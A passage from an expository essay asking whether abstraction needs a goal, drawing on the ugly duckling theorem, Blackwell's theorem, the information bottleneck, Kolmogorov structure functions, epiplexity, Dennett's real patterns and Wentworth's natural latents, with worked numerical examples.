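Nobody believes that, so some predicates must count for more than others. Blumson argues that we can't easily explain this by saying that most of the 16 are not real properties. Removing the predicates that nothing satisfies leaves the degree of resemblance at one third, because two things can share only predicates that something satisfies. Keeping only the most specific predicates, each true of just one kind of thing, gives every pair a resemblance of zero. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed an intermediate rule, under which "red and square" is a property if something is both, but "red or square" is not. However, "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", so if "red" and "red and square" are different properties, "red" is a disjunction of two properties and the rule excludes it. The same applies to "square". The rule can keep both only if "red", "square"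 and "red and square" are the same property, in which case each thing has just one property and again shares none with anything different from it.

Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and give them weights, but the theorem doesn't establish where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman, who made a similar argument about similarity, took them to express importance to somebody. David Lewis took them to express how *natural* a property is, regardless of who is looking.

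### Weights without wants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives "electrically charged" as more natural than "electrically charged and not part of a fish". On David Lewis's view, this would be true even if intelligent life had never existed. He ranked properties by how short their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones, which he expected physics to find. Critics reply that the ranking projects human concerns onto the world. A technical worry is that properties like "green" may have only infinitely long definitions in terms of physics, in which case they cannot be ranked by length.

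Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, also ranks by length, but without a list of natural properties or a goal. The paper treats each predicate as the output of programs that generate the objects it is true of, and gives shorter programs more weight. An adjustable number sets how much length counts, from a setting where only the shortest program matters to one where length has no effect and all objects become equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem.

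A language for the programs does appear. Suppose a predicate's weight halves for each basic term needed to express it with "and", "or" and "not", counting repeats. With "bombers" and "bluejays" as the basic terms, "bombers" has weight ½, "bombers or bluejays" has ¼, and "both or neither" takes four terms and has 1/16. The table shows the total weight of the shared predicates, excluding the one that is true of everything. The second column uses a different language, whose basic terms are "bombers" and "match", with "match" meaning "both or neither".

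| Pair | Basic terms "bombers", "bluejays" | Basic terms "bombers", "match" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both, bombers only | 1 | 1 |
| both, bluejays only | 1 | 0.56 |
| both, neither | 0.56 | 1 |

The two languages are equally rich, and each can define the other's terms. A speaker of the second language would find "bluejays" the contrived word, since it takes four terms to express. The example resembles Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one kind of relativity, which he traced to logic and language.

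Length can therefore weight predicates without a goal, but only relative to a language. In the scout's world, the probabilities give no reason to prefer one language over another, because all four situations are equally likely. That world is unusual, as was James's imaginary world of randomly combined properties in the first section. In the actual world, bombers come with fuel trucks, pilots and noise, while "match" comes with nothing in particular. Someone who thinks the weights come from the world can point to that difference. The theorem gives no reason to doubt this view, because it proves only that counting every predicate once will not find similarity.

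### What every utility function agrees on

Even without caring about similarity, we can ask whether some descriptions are better than others for every purpose. The statistician David Blackwell answered this in the 1950s. In the case of partitions, an agent learns only which group the world is in and then acts as well as possible. Blackwell proved that the agent can expect at least as much utility with partition P as with partition Q, for every utility function, if and only if P refines Q.

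One direction is easy to prove. If P refines Q, anyone who knows the group in P can work out the group in Q and do whatever they would have done knowing only the group in Q.

For the other direction, suppose P does not refine Q. Then some group in P contains two states that Q separates. Suppose an agent wins a prize of 1 for naming the correct group of Q. An agent with Q always wins. An agent with P can't tell the two states apart, so its answer is wrong in at least one of them. Q is therefore strictly better for this utility function as long as both states are possible, however unlikely they are.

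The general theorem also covers noisy messages. With noise, message A is at least as good as message B for everybody exactly when you can produce B by processing A, perhaps with some added randomness.

If two different partitions have the same number of groups, neither refines the other, because adding a distinction to a partition also adds a group. So no partition is better than another of the same size for every utility function. The letter carrier's eight houses can be split into two groups in 127 ways, and for any two of these splits, one is better for some goals and the other is better for others.

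Carrying more information doesn't necessarily make a partition better for everyone either. *Natural Abstraction* points out that a partition has to carry at least as much mutual information as another to be better for everyone, but that this is not enough. The post's example of a safe, used there to make a different point, shows that a message with more bits can be less useful. The safe has a password of five binary digits, all 32 passwords are equally likely, and a wrong attempt blows it up. Suppose opening it has a payoff of 1 and blowing it up has a payoff of -1,000. A message giving the first digit carries one bit but is useless, because any attempt is still too risky. A message that answers "is it 00000?" carries only 0.20 bits, but it lets the agent open the safe one time in 32.

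The prize in the proof also gives a stronger result. Take any partition with *k* groups, let the available actions be the names of its groups, and pay 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one. This partition earns 1 every time. Another partition can match it only if it never puts states from two of these groups together, which means that it refines the first. With at most *k* groups, the only such refinement is the partition itself. So every partition is the unique best of its size for some utility function, and the number of groups alone can't rule out any candidate. The letter carrier's prizes in the first section worked the same way.

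A goal alone can't decide which details to drop either. Suppose a parcel is in one of six lockers, arranged in two rows and three columns. A helper who can see the parcel sends a message to a player, who then names either the parcel's row, scoring 1 if correct, or its column, scoring 1.2 if correct.

- If the helper has two signals, the best plan is to signal the row, which always earns 1. Signals for two of the three columns would earn 1.2 two thirds of the time, or 0.8.
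- If the helper has three signals, the best plan is to signal the column, which always earns 1.2.

The player wants the same thing in both cases, yet the two best messages have zero mutual information. Someone who saw only the switch from rows to columns might well conclude that the player's goals had changed. *Natural Abstraction* gives a similar example and notes that one can extend it to any finite number of sizes, with each best partition unrelated to the others. A size limit can therefore strongly affect *which* details survive, but only once there are payoffs.

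### The information bottleneck

Engineers who compress speech face this problem in practice. Rate-distortion theory gives them the fewest bits, R(D), needed to keep the error within a tolerable level D, but only after they choose how heavily to penalize each error. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) called an arbitrary choice of penalties "an arbitrary feature selection". They also thought it virtually impossible to write down the correct penalties for sound, because what a listener picks up depends on the auditory system and on the speech heard early in life.

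They proposed to replace the penalties with a second variable. Let X be the signal, T its compressed description and Y something else that X gives information about, such as the words spoken. The *information bottleneck* is the encoding p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

The first term counts the bits that T keeps about the signal, and the second rewards the bits that T keeps about Y. When β = 0, the best description puts everything in one group. As β grows, T becomes as detailed as one likes. The solution has the same form as the one for decision-makers in the previous section:

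p(t|x) = p(t)·e^(−β·D(x,t)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the odds of Y given the signal x and the odds of Y given the description t. Tishby and colleagues stress that they never assumed this penalty and that it came out of the minimisation.

Suppose Y is whether there will be an air raid tomorrow, and what the scout has seen makes a raid 90% likely. Filing the sighting under a word that stands for an 80% chance has a penalty of 0.05 bits, while filing it under a word that stands for a 10% chance has a penalty of 2.5 bits. Two sightings that give the same odds of a raid can go under one word with no penalty, however different they look. The method therefore determines which sightings to treat as the same, and nobody has to specify the groups in advance.

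The formula determines which details to drop only relative to Y. In the scout's case, let X be the whole situation and Y the bombers. A description that keeps *r* bits about the bombers and nothing about the birds scores r − βr, where lower is better. If β is above 1, keeping the whole bit is best, and adding information about the birds would raise the score. If Y is the bluejays, the same formula keeps the birds. If Y is the whole situation, then I(T;Y) equals I(X;T), so every one-bit message scores 1 − β and they all tie, as they did at the start of the section.

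### Is choosing Y choosing a goal?

People who use the method mostly write as if choosing Y meant choosing a goal. Tishby and colleagues wrote that Y might be the transcript of a recording or the identity of the speaker, depending on which one wants to recognise, and that this choice determines the relevant features. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes Y as the variable "that is of interest". Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2022), in *A Linear Programming Approach for Resource-Aware Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, apply the method to maps for self-driving vehicles, where using fewer map cells speeds up route planning. Earlier planners kept the most detail near the vehicle. Larsson and colleagues find that notion of relevance somewhat arbitrary and want abstractions that need little input from a designer. But they call the content of Y task-relevant information,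 and their example is the probability that each cell of the finest map is occupied. If Y contains only that, it doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a bollard.

More precisely, choosing Y means choosing a score, which is one of the senses of "goal" in the first section. Suppose an agent uses T to forecast Y, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With the best possible forecasts, the average penalty is H(Y|T), which equals H(Y) − I(T;Y). Keeping as many bits as possible about Y is therefore the same as minimizing this average penalty. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* says researchers noticed this link to ordinary rate-distortion coding only later.

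Choosing Y specifies a goal only crudely. A general who dreads a surprise raid and one who dreads a false alarm would pick the same Y, because the formula has no way to give one error a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 1. The closest one can come is to leave the birds out of Y altogether. Similarly, if Y is the password to the safe, the bottleneck ranks a message giving the first digit, which carries a full bit, above a message that carries less information but would sometimes open the safe.

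Y also doesn't have to be something anyone wants to know. Tishby and colleagues mention recordings of nerve cells, where the stimulus and the response together define what is relevant, though an experimenter did decide to record them. Y could also be the future of X, in which case the only standard for keeping a detail would be whether it helps predict that future. It is harder to say whether prediction is a goal or just what any model of the world has to do.

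### What the world might still contribute

A limit on size, then, doesn't determine the content of an abstraction, but the world may still favour some content over other content. The ugly duckling theorem counts all predicates equally, and under Blackwell's theorem a single eccentric utility function can block a preference that all the others share. Both leave out the kind of structure that could favour particular content. *Natural Abstraction* identifies much the same problem in its own basic model, and finds that abstractions agree at some sizes once all the agents act in a shared world.

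A small change to the hangar shows how much this can matter. Suppose that fuel trucks, pilots and anti-aircraft guns are there exactly when the bombers are, while the bluejays remain independent. There are still four situations and seven two-group messages, and each message is still the best one for some goal. Now let the penalty for a wrong guess about each of the five items be a random number between 0 and 1. Reporting whether the bombers are there settles four items and reporting whether the bluejays are there settles one, so reporting the bombers is best unless the penalty for the bluejays exceeds the other four combined. That happens in one draw out of 120, compared with half of draws when bombers and bluejays were the only items.

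The figure depends on treating trucks, pilots and guns as separate things to care about. If one instead drew a partition at random from the seven and rewarded naming its groups, the bombers would be the best message only one time in seven, the same as any other message. Real goals are probably more like the first draw, since people who care about an air force tend to care about its fuel and pilots too.

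## Can the data alone separate structure from noise?

In the last version of the hangar, one yes-or-no answer about the bombers also described the fuel trucks, the pilots and the guns. Regularities like this make the data shorter to describe, which suggests that we can decide what to drop without referring to anyone's goals, by keeping the regularities and dropping the randomness. Counting bits is enough to tell whether one description is shorter than another.

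### The shortest program

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Writing down every flip takes 1,000 bits. A shorter description gives the number of heads, then specifies which sequence with that many heads occurred. There are 1,001 possible counts, so the count takes about 10 bits. About 2^464 sequences have exactly 900 heads, so specifying one takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the original length, and it still determines every flip.

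The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program can begin with a translator from one language into another. This constant hardly matters for long strings, whereas the choice of basic terms did matter in the scout's tiny world.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, develop Kolmogorov's 1974 proposal for splitting a description into structure and noise. A model of a string x is a set S of strings that contains x. The first part of a *two-part code* is a program of length K(S) that lists S. The second part gives the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best model is the one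 with the smallest total length. Statisticians often use a probabilistic version, which minimises L(H) − log₂P(x|H), where L(H) is the length of a hypothesis H and −log₂P(x|H) is the number of bits needed to describe x once H is known.

Kolmogorov's *structure function* shows what a model of limited length can achieve:

h_x(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the coin, a model with almost no length can only be "all sequences of 1,000 flips", which leaves 1,000 bits for the second part. With about 10 bits, the model can be "all sequences with 900 heads", which leaves 464. If the flips have no other pattern, each further bit in the model saves only one bit in the second part, so the total stays at 474. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the simplest model that reaches the shortest total the *minimal sufficient statistic*. In their view, it contains all the meaningful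 information in x, and the rest is noise. For a table of planetary observations, the meaningful part would be the laws of gravity.

They call the rest noise because a sequence that is typical of its model passes every simple test that nearly all the model's other members pass. Their example is sending a picture of rain through a channel with little capacity. The sender can transmit that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver place the drops at random, and the new picture will do as well as the original.

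The method can separate pattern from noise, and the pattern is enough unless an agent needs a particular detail that has no pattern. A gambler who bet on the 637th flip needs the result of that flip, which the method discards. The method would also treat the password to the safe in the previous section as noise, because its digits are random, but a burglar would need them.

### When the regularities do not fit either

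Now suppose the agent has room for only 3 bits. It has to sort the 1,001 possible counts into eight groups. (Kolmogorov complexities are too imprecise for such small budgets, so imagine that sender and receiver agreed on the groups beforehand.)

| How the eight groups divide the counts | Message for 900 heads | Bits still needed to name the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ranges | 876 to 1,000 | 536 |
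| Narrow ranges near 500, wide ones elsewhere | more than 550 | 990 |
| Remainder after division by 8 | remainder 4 | 997 |

A casino inspector who wants to catch slightly unfair coins should choose the ranges that are narrow near 500, because ranges of equal width would put 501 and 620 heads in the same group. The remainder after dividing by eight would suit someone who has one sweet for each toss that lands heads, shares them equally among eight children, and wants to know how many will be left over.

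The structure function does give an answer here: it selects the model with the fewest members, which for this sequence means the equal ranges. But it penalises a vague description by the number of bits still needed to specify the sequence, and that penalty can differ greatly from what an agent cares about. "Between 900 and 1,000 heads" leaves only 0.17 bits more to specify than "exactly 900", because relatively few sequences have more than 900 heads. "Between 800 and 900 heads" leaves 253 bits more. An agent who wants to know the count to within a hundred would find both descriptions equally good. An agent looking for two-headed coins would find the first one useless, because it doesn't separate 900 heads from 1,000.

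In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi made a practical version of the method by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with the size of the output from ordinary compression programs. They used it to compress and clean up various kinds of data, with good results, although the search was slow. Unlike Shannon's approach, theirs doesn't require knowing the probability of each possible message, but it still requires a measure of distortion.

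### Reusing the lossless map

Wentworth accepts that lossy compression depends on what one wants, but he thinks this matters less than it seems. He argues that any territory has a shortest lossless description, which depends only on the territory, and that lossy descriptions will very often reuse its methods. His example is a text file stored in a Huffman code, which gives frequent characters short codewords and rare characters long ones. Someone who later discards part of the text can keep the same codewords, as long as the loss doesn't change the character frequencies too much.

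That condition matters. Suppose a text uses four letters in random order, with A making up half, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. The Huffman codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 for a fixed-length code. If a lossy scheme keeps every second letter, the frequencies stay the same and the old codewords are still the best. If it drops every A instead, B makes up half of the remaining letters, and C and D a quarter each. The old codewords now average 2.5 bits per letter, while a new set would average 1.5.

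The code also doesn't determine whether to drop the As or every second letter, so agents with different goals might share a vocabulary but disagree about what to say with it.

Wentworth also compares two ways to represent DNA. Writing it as a string in a four-letter alphabet is useful for a very wide range of goals. An MD5 hash of that string, a short fingerprint that software can use to check whether two files are identical, is useful for only a few. Changing one letter of the DNA scrambles the hash, so closely related organisms have similar strings but unrelated hashes. A doctor and a historian of migration could both start from the string. This is good evidence that people can share a description without sharing a goal. But the string keeps the entire sequence, so the example doesn't show that they would keep the same parts if they had to shorten it.

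A bounded agent can't count on having the shortest description, because no program can compute K(x) for every string. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that one can get closer and closer to the best two-part code by running more programs, but can't in general compute how good the fit is. The *meaningful* information in a string can also have little to do with coins or planets. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that a string's minimal sufficient statistic can contain the information needed to work out which programs up to a certain length eventually stop, a question no program can answer in general. For some unusual strings, according to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the explicit minimal sufficient statistic is essentially the string itself, so there is no noise to drop.

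### Random to whom?

Whether a string looks like structure or noise can depend on how much computing time the observer has. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips. Cryptography relies on such generators, though nobody has proved that they exist. If one of them turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the shortest program for the output is no longer than the generator and seed combined, perhaps a few thousand bits. By Kolmogorov's measure, then, the string is nearly all regularity. But an observer who doesn't know the seed might have to try 2^256 seeds to find that regularity, and with limited computing time will see only noise.

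Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define structure relative to an observer's computing time. Let X be random data and T a limit on computing steps. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any given string and also produce random samples. The best program P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the second term at P* is the *time-bounded entropy*. The first measures the structure that an observer with T steps can use, and the second measures what still looks random.

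True coin flips have low epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A repeating string like 010101 also has low epiplexity, however long it is, because its pattern is short. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to efficient programs, pseudorandom strings resemble coin flips, with time-bounded entropy almost equal to their length and epiplexity close to a constant.

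Searching through all programs isn't feasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss, which is roughly how poorly it predicts each new piece of data, falls during training. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a crude estimate of how much the network has learned. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous, and they also use a slower one, in which a student network learns from samples that a teacher network produces, and they count the bits needed to encode those samples. The crude estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data in the same order by how much structure they have.

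Their simplest experiment uses a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its state and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 they quickly learned to predict it perfectly, so the data had little structure and little randomness. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data looked entirely random. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which indicated a lot of structure along with some randomness. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with unlimited time could predict every row by applying them.

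Another experiment with rule 54, more informative about abstraction, compared two kinds of network. The first had to predict the final row directly. With more compute, it predicted better and its epiplexity rose, probably because it was learning to recognise shapes that move along the row and to anticipate their collisions. The second could write out the rows in between. It did worse at first, but beyond a certain amount of compute it suddenly improved and its epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues infer these strategies from the measurements, so they are plausible but not certain. If the inferences are right, the moving shapes were worth learning only when compute was scarce, even though the task and the score never changed.

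This is the best evidence so far that an agent's limits can determine the content of its abstractions. The networks were still scored on predicting the final row, and every wrong cell counted, but nobody had to favour moving shapes over anything else on the row. Finzi and colleagues consider this reversal uncommon and expect more computation to usually reveal more structure in natural data.

The amount of structure also depends on the order of the data. In one experiment, networks learned from records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Both formats contain the same information, but the second is harder to predict because the network has to work out how the game might have reached that position. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from it were about as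 good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. With little computing power, the difference in epiplexity disappeared.

There does not seem to be a published critique of epiplexity yet. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies it to markets, describes another way it depends on the observer. A risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of market crises, but if the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply. What counts as structure therefore depends on what the learner already has, as well as on its computing time.

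Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, whatever that structure is about, and doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. In their comparison, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less, and small images had the least, with over 99% of the information in the images looking random. This may help explain why training on text carries over to so many other tasks. But an agent without room for all of P* can't use epiplexity alone to decide which part of the text to learn, so it faces the same problem as in the example of the coin and the 3 bits. A faint shadow on an X-ray may account for very few of the bits in the image, so a small network could shorten its description more by modelling the ribs, even if a doctor would prefer that it model the shadow.

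### Two patterns in the same dots

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) had already connected patterns with compression and the resources that computing requires. He printed several frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form a row of bars, and let random noise flip some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can also send "bars, with the following exceptions". If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 725 bits, so the message is still shorter. If half are wrong, listing them takes about 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

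Dennett thinks that how much we want to record about the exceptions depends on our interests. Someone who needs an exact copy has to list them all. Someone else may want to know only that a quarter of the dots are wrong, and a third person may ignore the noise and report only the bars.

In his main example, two gamblers bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong often. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his predictions take much more work. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his simpler system lets him place more bets.

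At even odds, a gambler who always stakes the best fraction of his money can expect it to double 1 − H_b(e) times per bet, where e is how often he is wrong. If Jones is wrong a third of the time, he gets 0.08 doublings per bet, while Brown gets 0.71. Jones therefore keeps up if he can place about nine bets in the time Brown needs for one. Both men want to get rich and both watch the same dots, so they use different patterns because of the time each prediction takes, not because of their goals.

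Dennett says the choice between patterns also depends on how dangerous errors are, and that evolution has usually made this choice for us in the design of our senses. If one wrong bet could ruin him, Jones would have good reason to learn Brown's pattern. Dennett even thinks two people could interpret someone's beliefs differently, both predict her behaviour reliably in the long run, and still disagree about a crucial decision, with no deeper fact to settle who was right. In that case, he writes, the choice of pattern would be "up to the observer".

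People who think abstraction needs a goal can accept most of this, since the data don't determine how much noise to tolerate. But the data do limit the choice, which is an important point for their opponents. An observer can choose only among patterns that shorten the description. Neither gambler created the bars by wanting them, and a gambler who bets on a pattern that isn't there will do no better than chance. Dennett makes this point about astrology, noting that people have become rich from its patterns only by selling them to others.

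McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that we can separate real patterns from the others at all. We can write any series of measurements as a pattern plus a remainder in infinitely many ways, because whatever pattern we choose, the remainder is the difference between it and the data. He argues that no available criterion distinguishes the patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that don't, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

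That conclusion seems too strong if compression is the test. Treating a random string as a pattern and subtracting it from the data generally saves no bits, because describing the string takes about as many bits as it contains and what remains is usually no easier to describe. But McAllister's examples do show that many patterns in the same data can pass the test at the same time. Measured against the Earth's crust, the sea surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies from place to place, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Oceanographers attribute this last difference, and many other local ones, to tides, currents, winds and the density of the water.

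A complete description of the sea could include all of these patterns. If it had room for only one, a rule that minimises the average error in height would keep the bulge at the equator, because it is by far the largest. A harbour pilot would keep the tides instead.

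## Does prediction pick out concepts without any further goal?

A tide gauge in a harbour registers every wave that hits it. Hardly any of those waves carry information about the next port along the coast, but the tide does, because the Moon raises the water in both places. This suggests a rule of keeping only the information that a piece of the world carries about distant places and times. The rule doesn't depend on what the harbour pilot wants or on which pattern is largest.

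Wentworth's account of abstraction is a mathematical version of this rule. If he is right, a bounded agent only has to try to predict distant things, and the structure of the world largely determines which concepts it forms.

### Information at a distance

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth uses the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10^23), but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. Someone across the room may need those six numbers, but the jiggling of the particles has almost no effect that far away.

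His *telephone theorem* explains why so little gets through. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. If we draw nested shells around the bottle, any influence must cross one shell to reach the next. Information about the bottle that is lost at one shell can't reappear further out, so the amount left never rises and eventually levels off. In the limit, only information that passes almost perfectly from shell to shell remains. If a bit has a 1% chance of flipping at each shell, it gives 0.92 bits of information about its original value after one shell, but only 0.013 after 100.

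The high-order bits of a photograph, which came up in the comments on *No Abstraction Without a Goal*, also survive better than the low-order ones. In an invented example, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and two photographs of the same spot each misread it by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 levels with equal probability. Their highest bits match 99.4% of the time, and their lowest bits match about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

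Somebody has to decide what "far away" means, though, because it doesn't have to be physical distance. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked about a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Shells drawn along either beam preserve the signal that beam carries. Wentworth agreed that the abstraction can depend on the direction. He added that in other versions of his theory, instead of drawing shells, one looks for regions that share information, such as the cone of air that carries the cartoon.

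### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start instead with two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations equally well but each have their own *latent variables*. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variables contain hers.

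Imagine four lamps in a square. The two lamps in the top row always match, so call their common state S. The lower-left lamp is A and the lower-right lamp is B. S, A and B are independent fair coin tosses. The left column is then X₁ = (S, A) and the right column is X₂ = (S, B). Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions:

- A variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent once you know Λ, so that P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ)·P(x₂ | λ).
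- A variable Λ′ satisfies *redundancy* if each observable determines it alone, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* satisfies both. S qualifies because you can read it off either column, and once you know it, the left column gives no further information about the right one. This is true whatever an agent's goal is. But an agent that receives a prize for guessing A will be right half the time, with or without knowing S.

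Suppose the agent can see the left column but can store the answer to only one yes-or-no question about it. Like the scout's four situations, the column's possible states can be divided into two groups in seven ways.

| Question about the left column | Bits kept | Bits about the right column | Chance of guessing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the top lamp on? | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Is the bottom lamp on? | 1 | 0 | 100% |
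| Do the two lamps match? | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Is it one particular pattern (say, both on)? | 0.81 | 0.31 | 75% |

Three of these questions tied on bit count. Prediction breaks the tie in favour of S, provided the agent wants to predict the right-hand column.

The paper's first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. In the exact case, the proof starts from the fact that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the mediator's value, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because each is the redundant variable. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so once you know the mediator's value, the redundant variable has only one possible value.

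A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that you can work it out from any other mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because you can work out any other redundant variable from it. Two natural latents for the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in their labels.

The second theorem concerns translation. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ as she does and that his latent, like hers, mediates between X₁ and X₂. She can be certain that his latent determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the first theorem. For the "only if", Bob could use the whole left column as his latent, since nothing is left to learn about that column once you know all of it, so Alice's latent must be a function of the left column. He could also use the right column, so her latent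 must be a function of that too, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice used (S, A), her latent would still mediate, but Bob could be using (S, B), and then he couldn't work out A.

### Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare, so the conditions have to allow some error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those that would hold if the latent fully explained the connection between the observables. With two observables, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

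In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once she knows it. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches usually, but not always, have the same median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the proof lowers this to 0.058.

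Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6% of coins are that close.

Temperature is the paper's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaotic collisions also make the detailed states of well-separated chunks nearly independent once you know the temperature, so temperature is approximately a mediator. The paper presents this as an intuitive example and doesn't calculate the errors for a real gas.

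How well a natural latent can be approximated depends on the size of the chunks. If two lamps agree 90% of the time and all four combinations occur, the only quantity one can always read off either lamp alone is a constant. A constant can't explain why the lamps usually agree, so no exact natural latent exists. Using the state of one lamp as an approximate latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty for anyone who sees only the other, which is nearly half of what there is to know. If each side instead has nine lamps, each of which independently shows the same hidden bit with 90% reliability, the majority on either side is wrong less than once in a thousand times, and the uncertainty about the hidden bit falls to about 0.01 bits at most. Many everyday concepts may be natural for this reason, since a whole branch gives strong evidence about a tree even though a single splinter gives only weak evidence.

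Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when each observable exactly determines some shared quantity, and the observables are independent once you know that quantity. Many pairs of observables don't meet this condition even approximately.

### What the agents must already agree on

The agents must agree on how to divide up the observations, because the division affects which latents are natural. If Alice and Bob compare rows of lamps instead of columns, the top row is (S, S) and the bottom row is (A, B). These rows are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain, and the only natural latent is a constant. S is no longer a natural latent, even though the lamps and their probabilities are the same as before.

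Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan raised this problem in *Natural Abstractions*, an earlier critique of Wentworth's work. They distinguished the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the narrower claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. The hypothesis could be true even if the narrower claim is false. They also objected that the theorems available at the time dealt with infinite limits, that several central claims had no proof, and that hardly anyone had run experiments.

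Wentworth accepted most of this, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper partly answer the objection about infinite limits. He replied that physical locality strongly favours one way of dividing the world into variables, because no evolving creature is likely to receive sensory data that scrambles together five distant patches of space. But physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a reasonable description that mixes all the positions together. Locality probably rules out most of the strange divisions but leaves more than one possible.

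The agents must also make the same predictions, and approximate agreement may not be enough. Wentworth and Lorell discussed this weakness in a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Suppose, for example, that Alice thinks two random strings of 1,000 bits are unrelated, while Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that the second string is a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's predictions are worse than hers by less than 0.015 bits per pair of strings. Yet Alice doesn't need a latent, while Bob needs one that records whether the strings are copies and, if so, which string they share. This latent has an entropy of about 10 bits, and it is nearly natural in Bob's model because seeing one of the strings leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

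Alice would discover her mistake the first time she saw a copied pair, so the problem mainly affects agents who haven't yet encountered the rare case. A comment on the post questioned whether two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way.

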